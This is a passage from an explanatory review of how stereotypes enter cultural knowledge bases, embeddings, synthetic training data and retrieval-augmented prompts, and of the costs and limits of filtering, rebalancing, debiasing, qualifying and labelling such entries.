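The "terrorist" result resembles COMeT's triple about Muslims, but it is much easier to explain. Wikidata treated "terrorist" as an occupation and listed 37 Muslims and one Catholic under it. Each entry might be accurate, but the pattern also depends on whose religion editors record and whom they call a terrorist. Editors probably record a militant's religion more often when it seems relevant to the crime. The model then applies the pattern to every Muslim in the graph, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with terrorism.

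Fisher and colleagues present the link between "publisher" and Jewish people as a bias that counting would miss, since the Wikidata graph contained slightly more African American publishers than Jewish ones. But the graph labelled 16,280 people as African American and only 1,588 as Jewish, so publishers were about 1% of the Jewish group and 0.1% of the African American one. Adjusting the counts for group size would therefore have revealed the link. These percentages may not represent either group fairly, because Wikidata includes only people whom editors considered notable.

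The harm depends on how such vectors are used. A fact-checking program that relied on them might be less likely to confirm that a particular woman is a banker, even if she is. This could happen even if nobody had written a stereotype into the graph.

### How far the result depends on the method

The vectors start out random, so the associations must come from the graph, but the training method affects which ones become strong. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test for gender on Wikidata entries from 13 countries and regions. It used both TransE and ComplEx, which has a more complicated formula, and compared the occupations that each method ranked as most male or most female.

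TransE and ComplEx produced almost entirely different lists of the most male occupations. For the United States, France, Germany and Britain, their top 20 lists had no occupations in common. For India, the overlap between their top 80 lists was 0.09, measured as the number of shared occupations divided by the number that appear on at least one list. Two lists of 80 drawn at random from India's 430 occupations would have an overlap of about 0.10.

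Kenya's higher overlap of 0.70 is close to chance, because its data covered only 100 occupations, and two random lists of 80 drawn from them would share most of their entries and score about 0.67. For male occupations, at least, the methods agreed little more than chance would predict in either country.

Das and colleagues also found that the occupations with the largest gender gaps in Wikidata often ranked low in the embeddings, and concluded that the methods alter the bias in the data. That is probably part of the explanation, but the two rankings also use different measures. Their measure for the data subtracts the share of women who have an occupation from the share of men who have it, so it favours common occupations such as football player. Fisher and colleagues' method can give a high score to a rare occupation that only men have. Its top result for men in Wikidata was "baritone",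 with 44 men and no women.

Kraft and Usbeck report that Keidar and colleagues (2021) found Fisher and colleagues' scores unsuitable for comparing different types of embedding. They also describe a more direct test by Du and colleagues (2022), who changed a person's recorded gender, retrained the whole model and measured how its predictions changed. Across occupations, the measured bias correlated with the proportions of men and women in US census data. This test is close to the experiment missing for COMeT, because it changes a fact in the resource and keeps the rest the same.

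### Training on text that other models wrote

More recent work often trains a student model on cultural examples written by a teacher model, so the student may learn the teacher's stereotypes as well as its facts. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), the developers rewrote prompts to suit particular languages and cultures, had a teacher model answer them and trained other models on the answers. The results were more natural and better suited to each culture. But the developers acknowledge that biases could have passed from teacher to student, especially biases their tests wouldn't detect, and recommend that native speakers inspect samples of the data.

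*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) also uses synthetic examples, based on material retrieved from the web, to adapt models to different cultures, and checks that no training example exactly matches a test question. This check makes the test scores more trustworthy, but it can't detect stereotypes. If the training examples and test questions reflect the same stereotype, learning it could raise the score.

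Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured what happens when a model trains on its own output several times in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on short professional biographies written by people and covering 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies, each beginning with the opening words of a real one, trained it on these and repeated the process.

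The researchers measured bias by comparing how well the model recognised each occupation from real biographies of men and of women. The gap score rose from 10.3 to 13.2 after training on human-written biographies, and to 19.4 after five rounds of training on biographies the model had written. The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, which exaggerated patterns already in the data.

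The usual warning signs were less clear at first. After one round, the gap had already risen to 15.8, but the score on a general knowledge test had only dropped from 42.1% to 42.0%. By the fifth round, the score had fallen to 32.1%. The model also became better at predicting its training text, but this is a poor sign of quality because the model had written that text itself, and it was probably more repetitive than what people write.

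The gap did not always increase. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples instead of continuing real ones, the gap rose to 18.8 after two rounds but returned to 13.5 after five. By then, the model scored 24.6% on general knowledge, about the same as guessing, so the smaller gap is hardly an improvement. When each round of training started from an earlier version of the model, the final gap was 17.9 or 18.9, depending on how the biographies were produced. Training on synthetic text therefore increased the bias even when changes to the model didn't build up from round to round.

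A similar loop could arise with cultural assertions if a developer trained a model on Mango, which GPT-3.5 wrote, and then used that model to write a larger collection for training the next one. Proskurina and colleagues studied only gender and occupation, in English and with one small model, so their figures don't show what would happen to stereotypes about nations or religions. The figures are still a reason to measure those stereotypes after every round, because a general test may not show a change until later.

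## What happens when assertions are supplied in a prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put assertions into the prompt with the user's question. The assertions then affect only that answer, so their influence is easier to isolate than that of training data. Most tests of this method have measured accuracy and style, and few have checked for stereotypes.

### How retrieval works

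A collection of 167,000 assertions is too long to include with every question, so a program has to pick out a few. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation. Nguyen and colleagues tested it with Mango, using short scenes in which two people from different cultures talk. The program worked in four steps:

1. It turned every assertion into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors.
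2. It did the same with the description of the scene, after replacing the speakers' names with X and Y.
3. It kept the two assertions most similar to the scene, if their similarity was above 0.5.
4. It added them to the prompt, and a language model wrote the next line of dialogue.

The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

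Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A scene about a restaurant bill has the vector (3, 4), an assertion about tipping has (4, 3), and one about chopsticks has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5, so the tipping assertion's cosine similarity to the scene is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the chopsticks assertion's is 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. Both assertions would go into the prompt, although chopsticks have nothing to do with the bill.

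In one of the real scenes, an American called John is paying for dinner in Tokyo and wants to leave 10,000 yen for a bill of 8,000. Without any assertions in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had his friend Kenji thank him for the generous tip. When the prompt included the assertion that tipping is uncommon in Japan and can seem rude, GPT-3.5 had Kenji tell him to pay only the 8,000.

Other matches were looser. For a scene in which a Spanish woman has dinner with a Bedouin tribe in Jordan, the best match, with a similarity of 0.52, was an assertion that Bedouins are nomadic, hospitable and skilled at surviving in the desert. The score reflects whether two texts are about similar things, not whether the assertion is true or useful.

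### From a nation to one person

None of these steps checks whether a statement about a country fits the person in the conversation. In another Mango scene, Ali from Tunisia is planning his birthday in Tokyo with a Japanese friend, Hiroshi. Hiroshi suggests a traditional Japanese meal, and Ali suggests going on to the nightlife in Shibuya. Without assertions, GPT-3.5 had Hiroshi agree. After the program retrieved an assertion that birthdays in Japan involve "symbolic rituals, special meals, and a focus on traditional ceremonies", GPT-3.5 had Hiroshi also propose praying at a shrine and drawing paper fortunes.

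The scene included Hiroshi's nationality, Japanese, but nothing about his beliefs or tastes. The assertion didn't indicate how many Japanese people celebrate this way, so the model had no reason to treat him as a possible exception. All three raters preferred this version overall.

A chatbot given CANDLE's assertion that espresso is hard to find in China in its prompt might repeat it to a real user in a café in Shanghai. If the assertion were "Germans are disciplined", the chatbot might give a student in Berlin a stricter study plan than it would give a student in Rome. The student would never see the assertion, so they could hardly object to it.

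*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested systems built on small language models by changing only a demographic detail in each question. It counted the resulting change in the retrieved text as unfair in 28.5% of cases, and the change in the final answer as unfair in up to 33%. Race had the largest effect, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age.

Retrieved cultural assertions should often differ by country. A question about tipping, for example, should retrieve different assertions for Japan and the United States. But a program that only compares meanings can't determine when nationality is relevant, so it may also retrieve different assertions for a study plan, where nationality shouldn't matter.

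### Quizzes and dialogues

The earliest of these tests used CANDLE and GPT-3. Nguyen and colleagues collected 500 multiple-choice questions from quiz websites, such as which colour to wear at a Hindu funeral. GPT-3 answered them with no help, with the two most similar assertions from CANDLE, or with two that GPT-3 had written itself earlier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Topic | Questions | No assertions | GPT-3's own | CANDLE's |
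|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drinks | 88 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.2 |
| Behaviours | 125 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 63.2 |
| Rituals | 135 | 87.4 | 85.9 | 92.6 |
| Traditions | 152 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 79.6 |
| All | 500 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 81.4 |

With CANDLE's assertions in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 22 more questions correctly, 18 of them on rituals and traditions. With its own assertions, it answered eight fewer correctly, which could be chance. The quiz suited CANDLE, because quiz writers look for distinctive customs and CANDLE ranks them highly. Some of the answers may have come from the same web pages as the assertions. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

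For Mango's dialogue test, GPT-3.5 wrote the scenes and the first three lines of each conversation. Then GPT-3.5, Mistral Medium and Google's Bard each wrote the next line for 100 scenes, with and without assertions in the prompt. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair of lines without knowing which one was written with assertions. For all three models, the workers significantly preferred the lines written with assertions, which they found more specific and more culturally sensitive.

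When GPT-3.5 wrote whole dialogues instead of single lines, the advantage of supplying assertions was smaller. Raters preferred the version with assertions in 134 of 300 judgments (44.7%) and the one without in 122 (40.7%), and called the rest ties. This gap could easily be chance. The gaps for specificity (43.0% to 36.7%) and cultural sensitivity (28.3% to 22.7%) are larger but could also be chance.

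The scenes also gave the method an advantage. The researchers left out any scene for which the program found no similar assertion, so the results don't apply to conversations in general. GPT-3.5 gave the characters little more than a name, a nationality and an errand, so a national custom suits them better than it suits most real people.

When raters directly compared lines written with Mango's assertions and lines written with CANDLE's, they preferred each 46% of the time, even though Mango is nearly three times as large.

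### Mixed results in 2026

Tonga and colleagues gave 12 small models questions about Indonesian and Arab culture, together with either five assertions or one chain of actions from their Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph. On the Indonesian questions, the models gained an average of 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 with Mango's assertions. On the Arab questions, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

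These averages hide much larger changes in some models. The table gives accuracy on the Arab questions, which had three options each, so guessing would score about 33%. "Instruct" marks models with extra training in following instructions:

| Model | No help | Mango | Arabic assertions | Arabic chain | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 52.6 | 59.6 | 51.1 | 40.6 |
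| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 48.7 | 46.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 34.2 |
| Gemma2-9B Instruct | 57.3 | 47.0 | 42.9 | 49.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B Instruct | 49.3 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 34.4 |

Gemma lost 14 points and Llama lost 12 when given the Arabic assertions. One likely cause is that the graph's Arab entries describe only Egypt, while the questions cover 13 Arab countries. An Egyptian custom could easily mislead a model about Morocco. But all three Instruct models also fell to the level of guessing when the researchers gave them no assertions and asked them to reason step by step. Some of the losses may come from how these models responded to a changed prompt rather than from the content of the assertions.

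The results for stories were better. Three of the models wrote short stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt, and two raters per country scored them from 1 to 10. When the stories were in English, adding a chain from the graph raised the score for cultural relevance for every model and country, by 1.1 points on average. Mango's assertions raised it by 0.2. The results varied more in the local languages. The relevance score for Llama's Indonesian stories rose from 4.7 to 6.3, but the fluency score for Gemma's fell from 8.3 to 7.4.

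A larger study, *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025), found no such benefit. It compared stories that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote unaided, with a cultural knowledge base, and with Google search results. Nine people from each of ten countries rated stories about their own country, and the three methods did not differ significantly. The study had enough raters to detect a fairly small difference. However, the knowledge base contained no chains of actions, so Tonga and colleagues' chains may still be better suited to stories.

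### Whether strong models still benefit

None of these tests used a model close to the strongest of 2026. Tonga and colleagues tested models with at most nine billion parameters, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The results may not hold for larger models.

On a quiz about everyday life in ten countries, the researchers' knowledge base did not significantly improve results across the three models taken together. Web search helped Gemini, the only model they could test it with. On questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% with no help, 62.9% with the best knowledge-base method and 74.2% with search, because the web contains more about Ethiopia than the knowledge base does.

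Strong models can already produce much of what collections such as Mango contain. DeepSeek R1 could reproduce nearly all of GPT-3.5's good answers in Ziems and colleagues' test, so it would probably gain little from Mango.

An assertion can still work as a reminder. GPT-3.5 had itself written that tipping is uncommon in Japan, but it wrote that Kenji accepted the tip until that assertion appeared in the prompt. Stronger models probably need fewer such reminders. For them, the most useful assertions are likely to be about local customs that neither the models nor the web covers well.

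### What the tests scored

The CANDLE quiz and the Indonesian and Arab questions measured accuracy. Mango's raters judged whether a line of dialogue was natural, consistent, specific and culturally sensitive. Cultural sensitivity meant respecting and understanding the cultures, so an insult would presumably have scored badly, but a polite cliché might have scored well. Nguyen and colleagues had people rate Mango's assertions for stereotypes, but not the dialogues written with them.

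Tonga and colleagues didn't measure stereotyping in the stories either. They defined cultural relevance as how accurately a story reflects a country's traditions, customs, values and social norms. Adding recognisable customs can raise that score, but it is also the easiest way to write a cliché. In a small check of the assertions about weddings and death, native speakers considered 20% of those written in Japanese stereotyped or overgeneralised, and none of those written in Chinese. The story test did not include Japan.

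Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues print three versions of a story about a family meal in Mexico. They describe the one written without help as far more generic than the other two. The knowledge-base version has an adobe house, a granddaughter with ribbons in her braids, carne asada, guacamole and tequila. These details do make it more specific, but many Mexicans live in flats and might find the scene more like tourist advertising than their own family meals.

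The raters in both studies came from the countries concerned, so they would probably mark down a crude caricature. But they might not object to a flattering cliché, or to a majority custom presented as everyone's. Some of the stories rated more relevant may well have been more stereotyped too. Researchers could find out by having people rate the same stories for both relevance and stereotyping.

### Whether retrieved text makes answers more biased

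Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested for stereotypes with about 4,600 questions based on SeeGULL. In a typical question, the model is told that someone is a fighter and asked whether this person is Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. The only correct answer is that the model is unsure.

On its own, Gemini avoided the stereotypes better than any other combination of model and method. With search, it chose the stereotyped nationality far more often. The researchers suggest that web pages may have made the stereotypes look like facts. Search also made Gemini follow instructions less closely. In the other test, it sometimes summarised the subject instead of telling a story. Some of the increase in stereotyped answers may therefore have come from Gemini being less likely to answer "unsure".

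The knowledge base did less harm, even though it included SeeGULL's stereotypes. Averaged over the three models, the best way of using it slightly reduced stereotyped answers. That method left out an optional step in which the model checks whether each retrieved text is relevant and useful for answering the question. With the check, the models gave stereotyped answers more often, probably because a stereotype about fighters looks useful for guessing where a fighter comes from.

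The test covers only part of the problem because its questions go from a trait to a nationality, and a chatbot that knows where its user lives would make the opposite inference.

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) controlled what sixteen models retrieved. They collected 64,142 sentences from bias datasets that pair each stereotype with its opposite, such as "women don't know how to drive" and "men don't know how to drive". The models then answered questions that did not contain enough information to answer. In one, a boy and a girl have joined a maths class, and the question is who does badly at maths.

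The correct answer is again that nobody can tell, and Qwen2.5-7B gave it when it had no other text. After it retrieved the sentence "Girls are better at reading and boys are better at math", it chose the girl. The bias score for such questions is:

bias = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ all questions

A model that gives 30 stereotyped answers, 10 counter-stereotyped ones and 60 correct ones would score 20. These are some of the results with ten retrieved sentences:

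| Questions | Model | No retrieval | Stereotypes | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, English | GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Gender, English | Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| Gender, English | o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Religion, Chinese | Average of five models | 1.1 | 9.9 | −1.7 |
| Nationality, English | GPT-3.5 | 17.8 | 24.1 | Not tested |
| Nationality, English | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 11.8 | 17.0 | Not tested |

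This is good evidence that the retrieved text caused the change, because the model and the questions stayed the same. The effect also depended on the share of stereotypes in the collection. For Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, the gender score fell steadily from 24.0 to 10.2 as that share went from 100% to zero. Without retrieval, the score was 10.0.

The effect occurred even though the prompts included a warning that the sentences might contain stereotypes and an instruction to concentrate on the question. The effect was usually much smaller when the question included the facts needed to answer it, so the danger is greatest when a model has to answer without them.

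The collection had no section on nationality, and 68% of the sentences retrieved for questions about nationality were about race. Stereotypes about one kind of group can therefore make a model more biased about another. A developer who removed every insult to a nation would not necessarily prevent biased answers about nationality.

A model with a low bias score can also still give many stereotyped answers. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 95.9% of the ambiguous gender questions correctly without retrieval, 86.5% with stereotypes and 80.3% with their opposites. Combined with the bias scores, these figures imply that it gave stereotyped answers about 3% of the time without retrieval and about 12% with either kind of sentence. The opposites lowered the score only because they also produced more counter-stereotyped answers.

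These tests exaggerate the effect of a typical knowledge base, since every sentence in the collection was about a stereotype. Raters found only about 1% of CANDLE's assertions offensive, so most prompts would contain none of them. The results are more worrying for a collection such as StereoKG, or for questions that closely match the few offensive assertions.

The search method also affects how biased the answers are. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple word-matching program retrieved the smallest share of stereotypes but led to the highest bias in several models. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, with one document retrieved per question, in which the bias of the answers rose linearly with the bias of the vectors used for the search.

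Retrieval can also do harm by leaving groups out, which is the subject of *Towards FairRAG* (2026). Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues built their knowledge base partly from CultureBank, where about a quarter of the entries are about the United States. A search for a small country's customs may therefore return nothing, or return the customs of a larger neighbour.

### The case for knowledge that people can read

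The best argument for explicit assertions is still that people can inspect and correct them, unlike the knowledge inside a model. With retrieval, a developer can record which assertions were in the prompt when a chatbot insulted someone, then delete a doubtful one and ask the same question again. If the insult disappears every time the developer repeats this test, the assertion was very probably a cause. This is much harder to establish for a model trained on the collection.

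The prompt is still an incomplete record of what influenced an answer, because an assertion can lead a model to use knowledge that the assertion doesn't contain. When a quiz question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without a knowledge base. With some of the knowledge-base methods, models correctly chose Ethiopian Coffee, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned that club. One method had retrieved only a general text about sport in Ethiopia, which may have made the model more likely to choose a local team. A harmless sentence about a country might trigger a stereotype in the same way, and a developer who read the prompt would not find a stereotyped assertion to delete.

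The quality of assertions also depends on the people who write and check them. Kraft and Soulier tested models that had acquired Wikidata's knowledge through training, so their mixed results are only indirect evidence about prompts, but their explanation applies to prompts too. In her thesis, Kraft describes Wikidata's community as male-dominated, centred on the West and openly sexist, and argues that Wikidata's gaps reflect this. A prompt that presents such material as helpful information gives it more authority than it deserves.

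Kraft and Soulier therefore call for scrutiny by people outside the group that produced the knowledge. The argument for readable assertions still holds, but it requires this scrutiny. A Bedouin reader could object to an assertion about nomads and have it changed, if someone asks Bedouin readers to look. Doing this for every group in Mango would take a great deal of work.

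## Ways to reduce the harm and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to have a program delete suspicious entries from a knowledge base before anyone uses it. In 2021, Mehrabi and colleagues tested how such a filter affects a model. They ran ConceptNet's triples through the sentiment and regard classifiers from their audit, discarded those rated positive or negative, and retrained COMeT on the neutral ones.

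### Keeping only neutral statements

The retrained model was slightly more neutral about groups and noticeably worse at common sense:

| Measure | Original COMeT | Retrained COMeT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral output, by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral output, by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral output, by human judgement | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Variance across groups, by sentiment | 33.4 | 32.3 |
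| Variance across groups, by regard | 63.2 | 56.7 |
| Output that people accepted as valid | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Deleting ConceptNet's openly polarised triples only reduced the polarised share of COMeT's output from 37.4% to 36.8%, as measured by sentiment. If those triples had been the main source of COMeT's slant, the drop should have been much larger. GPT's original training and the test prompts are likelier sources, but the classifiers also miss a good deal of prejudice, so the experiment doesn't rule out ConceptNet as the main source.

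People's ratings showed a larger improvement than the classifiers' did. For every 1,000 triples, about 47 more were neutral but 59 fewer were valid, so some of the improvement may come from triples that make no sense, which are unlikely to insult anyone.

The filter probably lowered quality because it removed unpleasant facts along with slanders, and deserved praise along with flattery. If it covered triples about things as well as people, as the description suggests, the model also lost examples of what is dangerous or useful.

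A person could make these distinctions fairly cheaply. The sentiment classifier flagged about 4,600 triples about groups and the regard classifier about 3,600. Even if the two lists didn't overlap, one person spending 20 seconds on each triple could read all 8,200 in about 46 hours. Mehrabi and colleagues paid their raters around $11 an hour, and at that rate it would cost about $1,500 to have three people each read the full list. They would still miss any prejudiced triples that both classifiers had labelled neutral.

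Deletions also need upkeep. ConceptNet's developers had filtered out some harmful assertions that volunteers had contributed, but a later change in how the graph represented terms stopped the filters from working. The developers had to remove the assertions again in version 5.5.5.

### Balancing facts about people

Encyclopedic graphs contain few insulting statements that could be deleted, so researchers have tried to balance the facts instead. Kraft and Usbeck describe an experiment by Radstok and colleagues, who added women with the five most common occupations to training data from Wikidata and DBpedia. The resulting model predicted more women, but the gap between the share of women in its training data and the share in its predictions grew. The method also fails when there are no women to add, as with presidents of the United States.

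Du and colleagues added invented people to male-dominated occupations in Freebase, but the bias changed inconsistently from one occupation to another. They had more success identifying and removing the triples that contributed most to a bias. A similar approach might suit COMeT better than a filter based on tone, because it would target the triples that affect the output. However, it requires far more computation, and someone must first decide which outputs count as biased.

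Correcting a graph doesn't guarantee a fair model. *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) warns that biases can grow or change when a program turns a graph into vectors, so anyone who corrects a graph still has to test the vectors made from it.

 

### Adjusting word vectors

In 2017, Speer found that a program for analysing restaurant reviews ranked Mexican restaurants lower than their reviews or star ratings justified. The program used word vectors learned from the web, where "Mexican" often appears near "illegal". ConceptNet's 2017 page of posts, *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, explains how the developers tried to remove such associations from Numberbatch, the word vectors they build partly from the ConceptNet graph.

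For gender, they adapted a method by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues. A classifier first separates appropriate distinctions, such as "mother" and "father", from inappropriate ones, such as "homemaker" and "programmer". The program then finds the direction in the vectors that corresponds to gender and removes that part from the words that shouldn't have it. For a word's vector w and a gender direction g of length 1:

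new vector = w − (w · g) × g

In this invented example, g is (1, 0, 0), so the first number shows how far a word leans towards "he" (positive) or "she" (negative):

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (−2, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 1) |
| Receptionist | (−1, 3, 2) | (0, 3, 2) |
| Engineer | (2, 1, 4) | (0, 1, 4) |

The developers had no similar judgements about which ethnic and religious associations were inappropriate, so they tried to make the words for these groups uncorrelated with positive and negative words. This should weaken the link between "Mexican" and "illegal", but it may not weaken a neutral-sounding stereotype, such as the one linking Jewish people with finance.

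Version 17.04, the first with these changes, lost about 1% of its accuracy on word-meaning tests, which was within the margin of error. Speer also used three sets of word vectors to predict the sentiment of first names typical of white, black, Hispanic and Muslim people. The F-value, which compares the variation between these groups with the variation within them, was 15.6 for the popular word2vec vectors, 13.0 for GloVe and 3.8 for Numberbatch. Numberbatch was also the most accurate on ordinary positive and negative words, and Speer concluded that there was no trade-off between accuracy and reducing bias. But the three sets were built from different material, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the adjustment.

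An independent test had the same limitation. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained a classifier on positive and negative words and used it to estimate how negative each nationality or religion seemed. They divided each estimate by the total, which gave every group a share p. For t groups:

score = sum of p × log(p × t)

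The score is zero if all the shares are equal. With two groups and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.19. These are the results:

| Groups | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origins | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religions | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Numberbatch's bias score was 19 times lower than word2vec's for national origins but only 3.5 times lower for religions. The test measures negative sentiment, which is close to what the developers adjusted, so it may miss other stereotypes. It would also give a perfect score to vectors that made every nationality seem equally bad.

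### Whether the associations are gone

In the invented example, "nurse" and "engineer" no longer differ in gender, but "nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist". A program could use such neighbours to work out which words were closer to "she" before the adjustment. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this works with real vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and used a program to sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 99.9% of the time before Bolukbasi's adjustment and 92.5% after it. In another test, a classifier trained on 1,000 adjusted words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

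Gonen and Goldberg tested only gender bias, and they did not test Numberbatch. Their criticism probably applies to nationality too, since removing one direction leaves most of a word's neighbours in place. O'Reilly's *De-biasing language* raises the same doubt about race and calls for a study.

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) found that the standard method of adjusting word embeddings to reduce gender bias made an occupation classifier more biased. The paper's explanation is that the method provides a clearer signal of gender, presumably because words such as "she" keep their gender information while other words lose it.

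Speer later acknowledged on Luminoso's website that "de-biasing" is a "somewhat overpromising" term, because a model can still learn prejudice at other stages. Adjusting the vectors also leaves the graph unchanged, so it doesn't help a system that reads the triples directly. Mehrabi and colleagues found the triple about churches and brainwashing in a later version of ConceptNet.

### Adding the missing details

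Deleting a statement is a poor remedy when it is true of some people in some places. It would be better to record how many people the statement fits, where and when it applies, where it came from and whether anyone disagrees. Kraft and Usbeck describe a proposal by Gianluca Demartini to ask contributors for evidence and record their backgrounds. Demartini had asked people whether Catalonia is part of Spain and received conflicting answers.

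A survey of Indian students by Dev, Goval and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, supplies most of these details for one stereotype:

| Detail | Bare assertion | Qualified assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gujaratis are business people | Some students know a stereotype that Gujaratis are business people |
| Quantity | None | 24 of 655 respondents; no figure for how many Gujaratis are in business |
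| Region | None | All 24 were in western India; none in the north, south or east |
| Date | None | Published in 2023 |
| Source | None | Open-ended survey at public universities |
| Disagreement | None | Unknown, since respondents did not say whether they believed it |

The qualified version is no longer a claim about Gujaratis, because the survey is evidence only of what students had heard. A survey can, however, support a claim about a custom, as Madhusudan and colleagues' survey of Indian regions does.

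Collecting such details takes a lot of work. That survey collected 15,275 answers from 25 people to cover 611 questions in one country. At 25 answers each, checking CANDLE's 28,711 clusters about countries would take more than 700,000 answers, and someone would have to repeat the work as customs changed. Recording contributors' religion or caste also creates a privacy risk. Dev and colleagues made those questions voluntary and published only totals.

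Qualified entries are also harder to use. They take up more of a prompt, and a model such as COMeT, which learns from triples, has no place for a date or a region. A developer who shortens them to save space may well remove the words that made them accurate.

### Asking the people described

Dev and colleagues let participants write their own lists of stereotypes, to find ones that researchers and language models had not produced. They distributed 800 surveys at urban and suburban universities in four parts of India, with the help of local coordinators. Each participant listed between 5 and 15 stereotypes and received 1,000 rupees. The 655 usable responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes, including 327 about regions and states, 165 about religion and 121 about caste. The stereotypes covered about 500 group terms missing from two earlier collections.

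The usable responses cost 655,000 rupees (about $8,000 at the time), or roughly $4 per stereotype, not counting the coordinators' pay. Mango's assertions cost less than a tenth of a cent each, but they came from GPT-3.5, which could only supply what was in its training text.

The students were more varied than a typical group of online workers, because public universities in India reserve places for disadvantaged groups. But 92.5% were aged 18 to 24. Only 6% identified as Scheduled Castes and 4% as Scheduled Tribes, compared with about 17% and 9% of the population in the 2011 census. The survey had no site in the north-east, so the collection probably contains very few views from the region, even though six respondents elsewhere listed the insulting stereotype that people from the north-east are "chinese".

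A group's own members can also supply harsh entries about their group. Muslim participants listed "terrorist" as a stereotype of Muslims, and participants from Scheduled Castes listed "uneducated" for Dalits. They were reporting stereotypes they knew, so a developer shouldn't treat these entries as how the group describes itself.

If members of a group review the entries about it, the project must decide how many objections are enough to remove an entry. Suppose three members check each entry, and each independently objects to 5% of the harmless ones by mistake. If one objection is enough, the collection loses about 14% of its harmless entries. If two are required, it loses less than 1%, but a minority within the group can be outvoted every time. For example, a Dalit reviewer might object to an account of Hindu weddings that two Brahmin reviewers consider accurate. Storing the disagreement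 with the entry would at least let users see it.

### Labelling stereotypes instead of deleting them

A program may need information about a stereotype to recognise a hostile joke that relies on it. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) makes a related argument about knowledge bases, where unlabelled stereotypes can go unnoticed among ordinary facts. If developers label them, a chatbot can skip them and a moderation tool can search for them. The triple (muslim, Causes, terrorism) would then be recorded as a false belief that some people hold about Muslims.

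There is little direct evidence that labeling stereotypes in a knowledge base reduces harm. Deshpande and colleagues reported that StereoKG slightly improved hate speech detection on a small set of posts that required cultural knowledge, but its entries had no labels to separate stereotypes from cultural facts. In Zhang and colleagues' retrieval tests, a general warning in the prompt about stereotypes did not stop answers from becoming more biased. A label on each entry might work better because it identifies the specific statements that are stereotypes.

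*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models can use knowledge of bias to avoid it. It describes a way to find the neurons, or small units of a language model, that are active when the model recognises bias. In one example, the researchers used three yes/no questions about race and problem-solving to find these neurons, then strengthened them. The model became less likely to choose stereotyped continuations and more likely to choose neutral ones, including for racial stereotypes that the questions hadn't mentioned. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

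Labels can also get lost. Developers often copy entries between collections, and a program that expects triples will drop a label stored as a fourth part. Keeping labelled stereotypes in a separate file would be safer, because someone who wants general knowledge wouldn't download them by accident. People would still have to agree on which entries to label.

### Warnings and actual use

Nguyen and colleagues warn against using CANDLE in applications without a thorough review, but in the same paper they give its assertions to GPT-3 for a quiz and a sample conversation, and they describe no such review. This is defensible in a research test, where nobody relies on the answers, but it also shows other developers how to use the collection without checking it.

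ConceptNet has had much wider use. Mehrabi and colleagues list systems that used it to answer questions, write sarcastic remarks and generate dialogue, and other systems that took background knowledge from COMeT. Luminoso used a version of Numberbatch in its commercial products. ConceptNet's download page for Numberbatch mentions stereotypes mainly to say that its vectors are less prejudiced than competing ones.

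Kraft and Usbeck recommend publishing more specific documentation with each resource, including who wrote and checked the entries, what the resource is for and whom to contact about problems. This would help a developer judge whether a collection suits a given use, but somebody would still have to read the entries. If three people each spent 20 seconds on every one of CANDLE's 60,000 cluster summaries, the review would take about 1,000 hours of work and cost around $11,000 at $11 an hour. Finding readers from all 386 places, religions and occupations would cost more.
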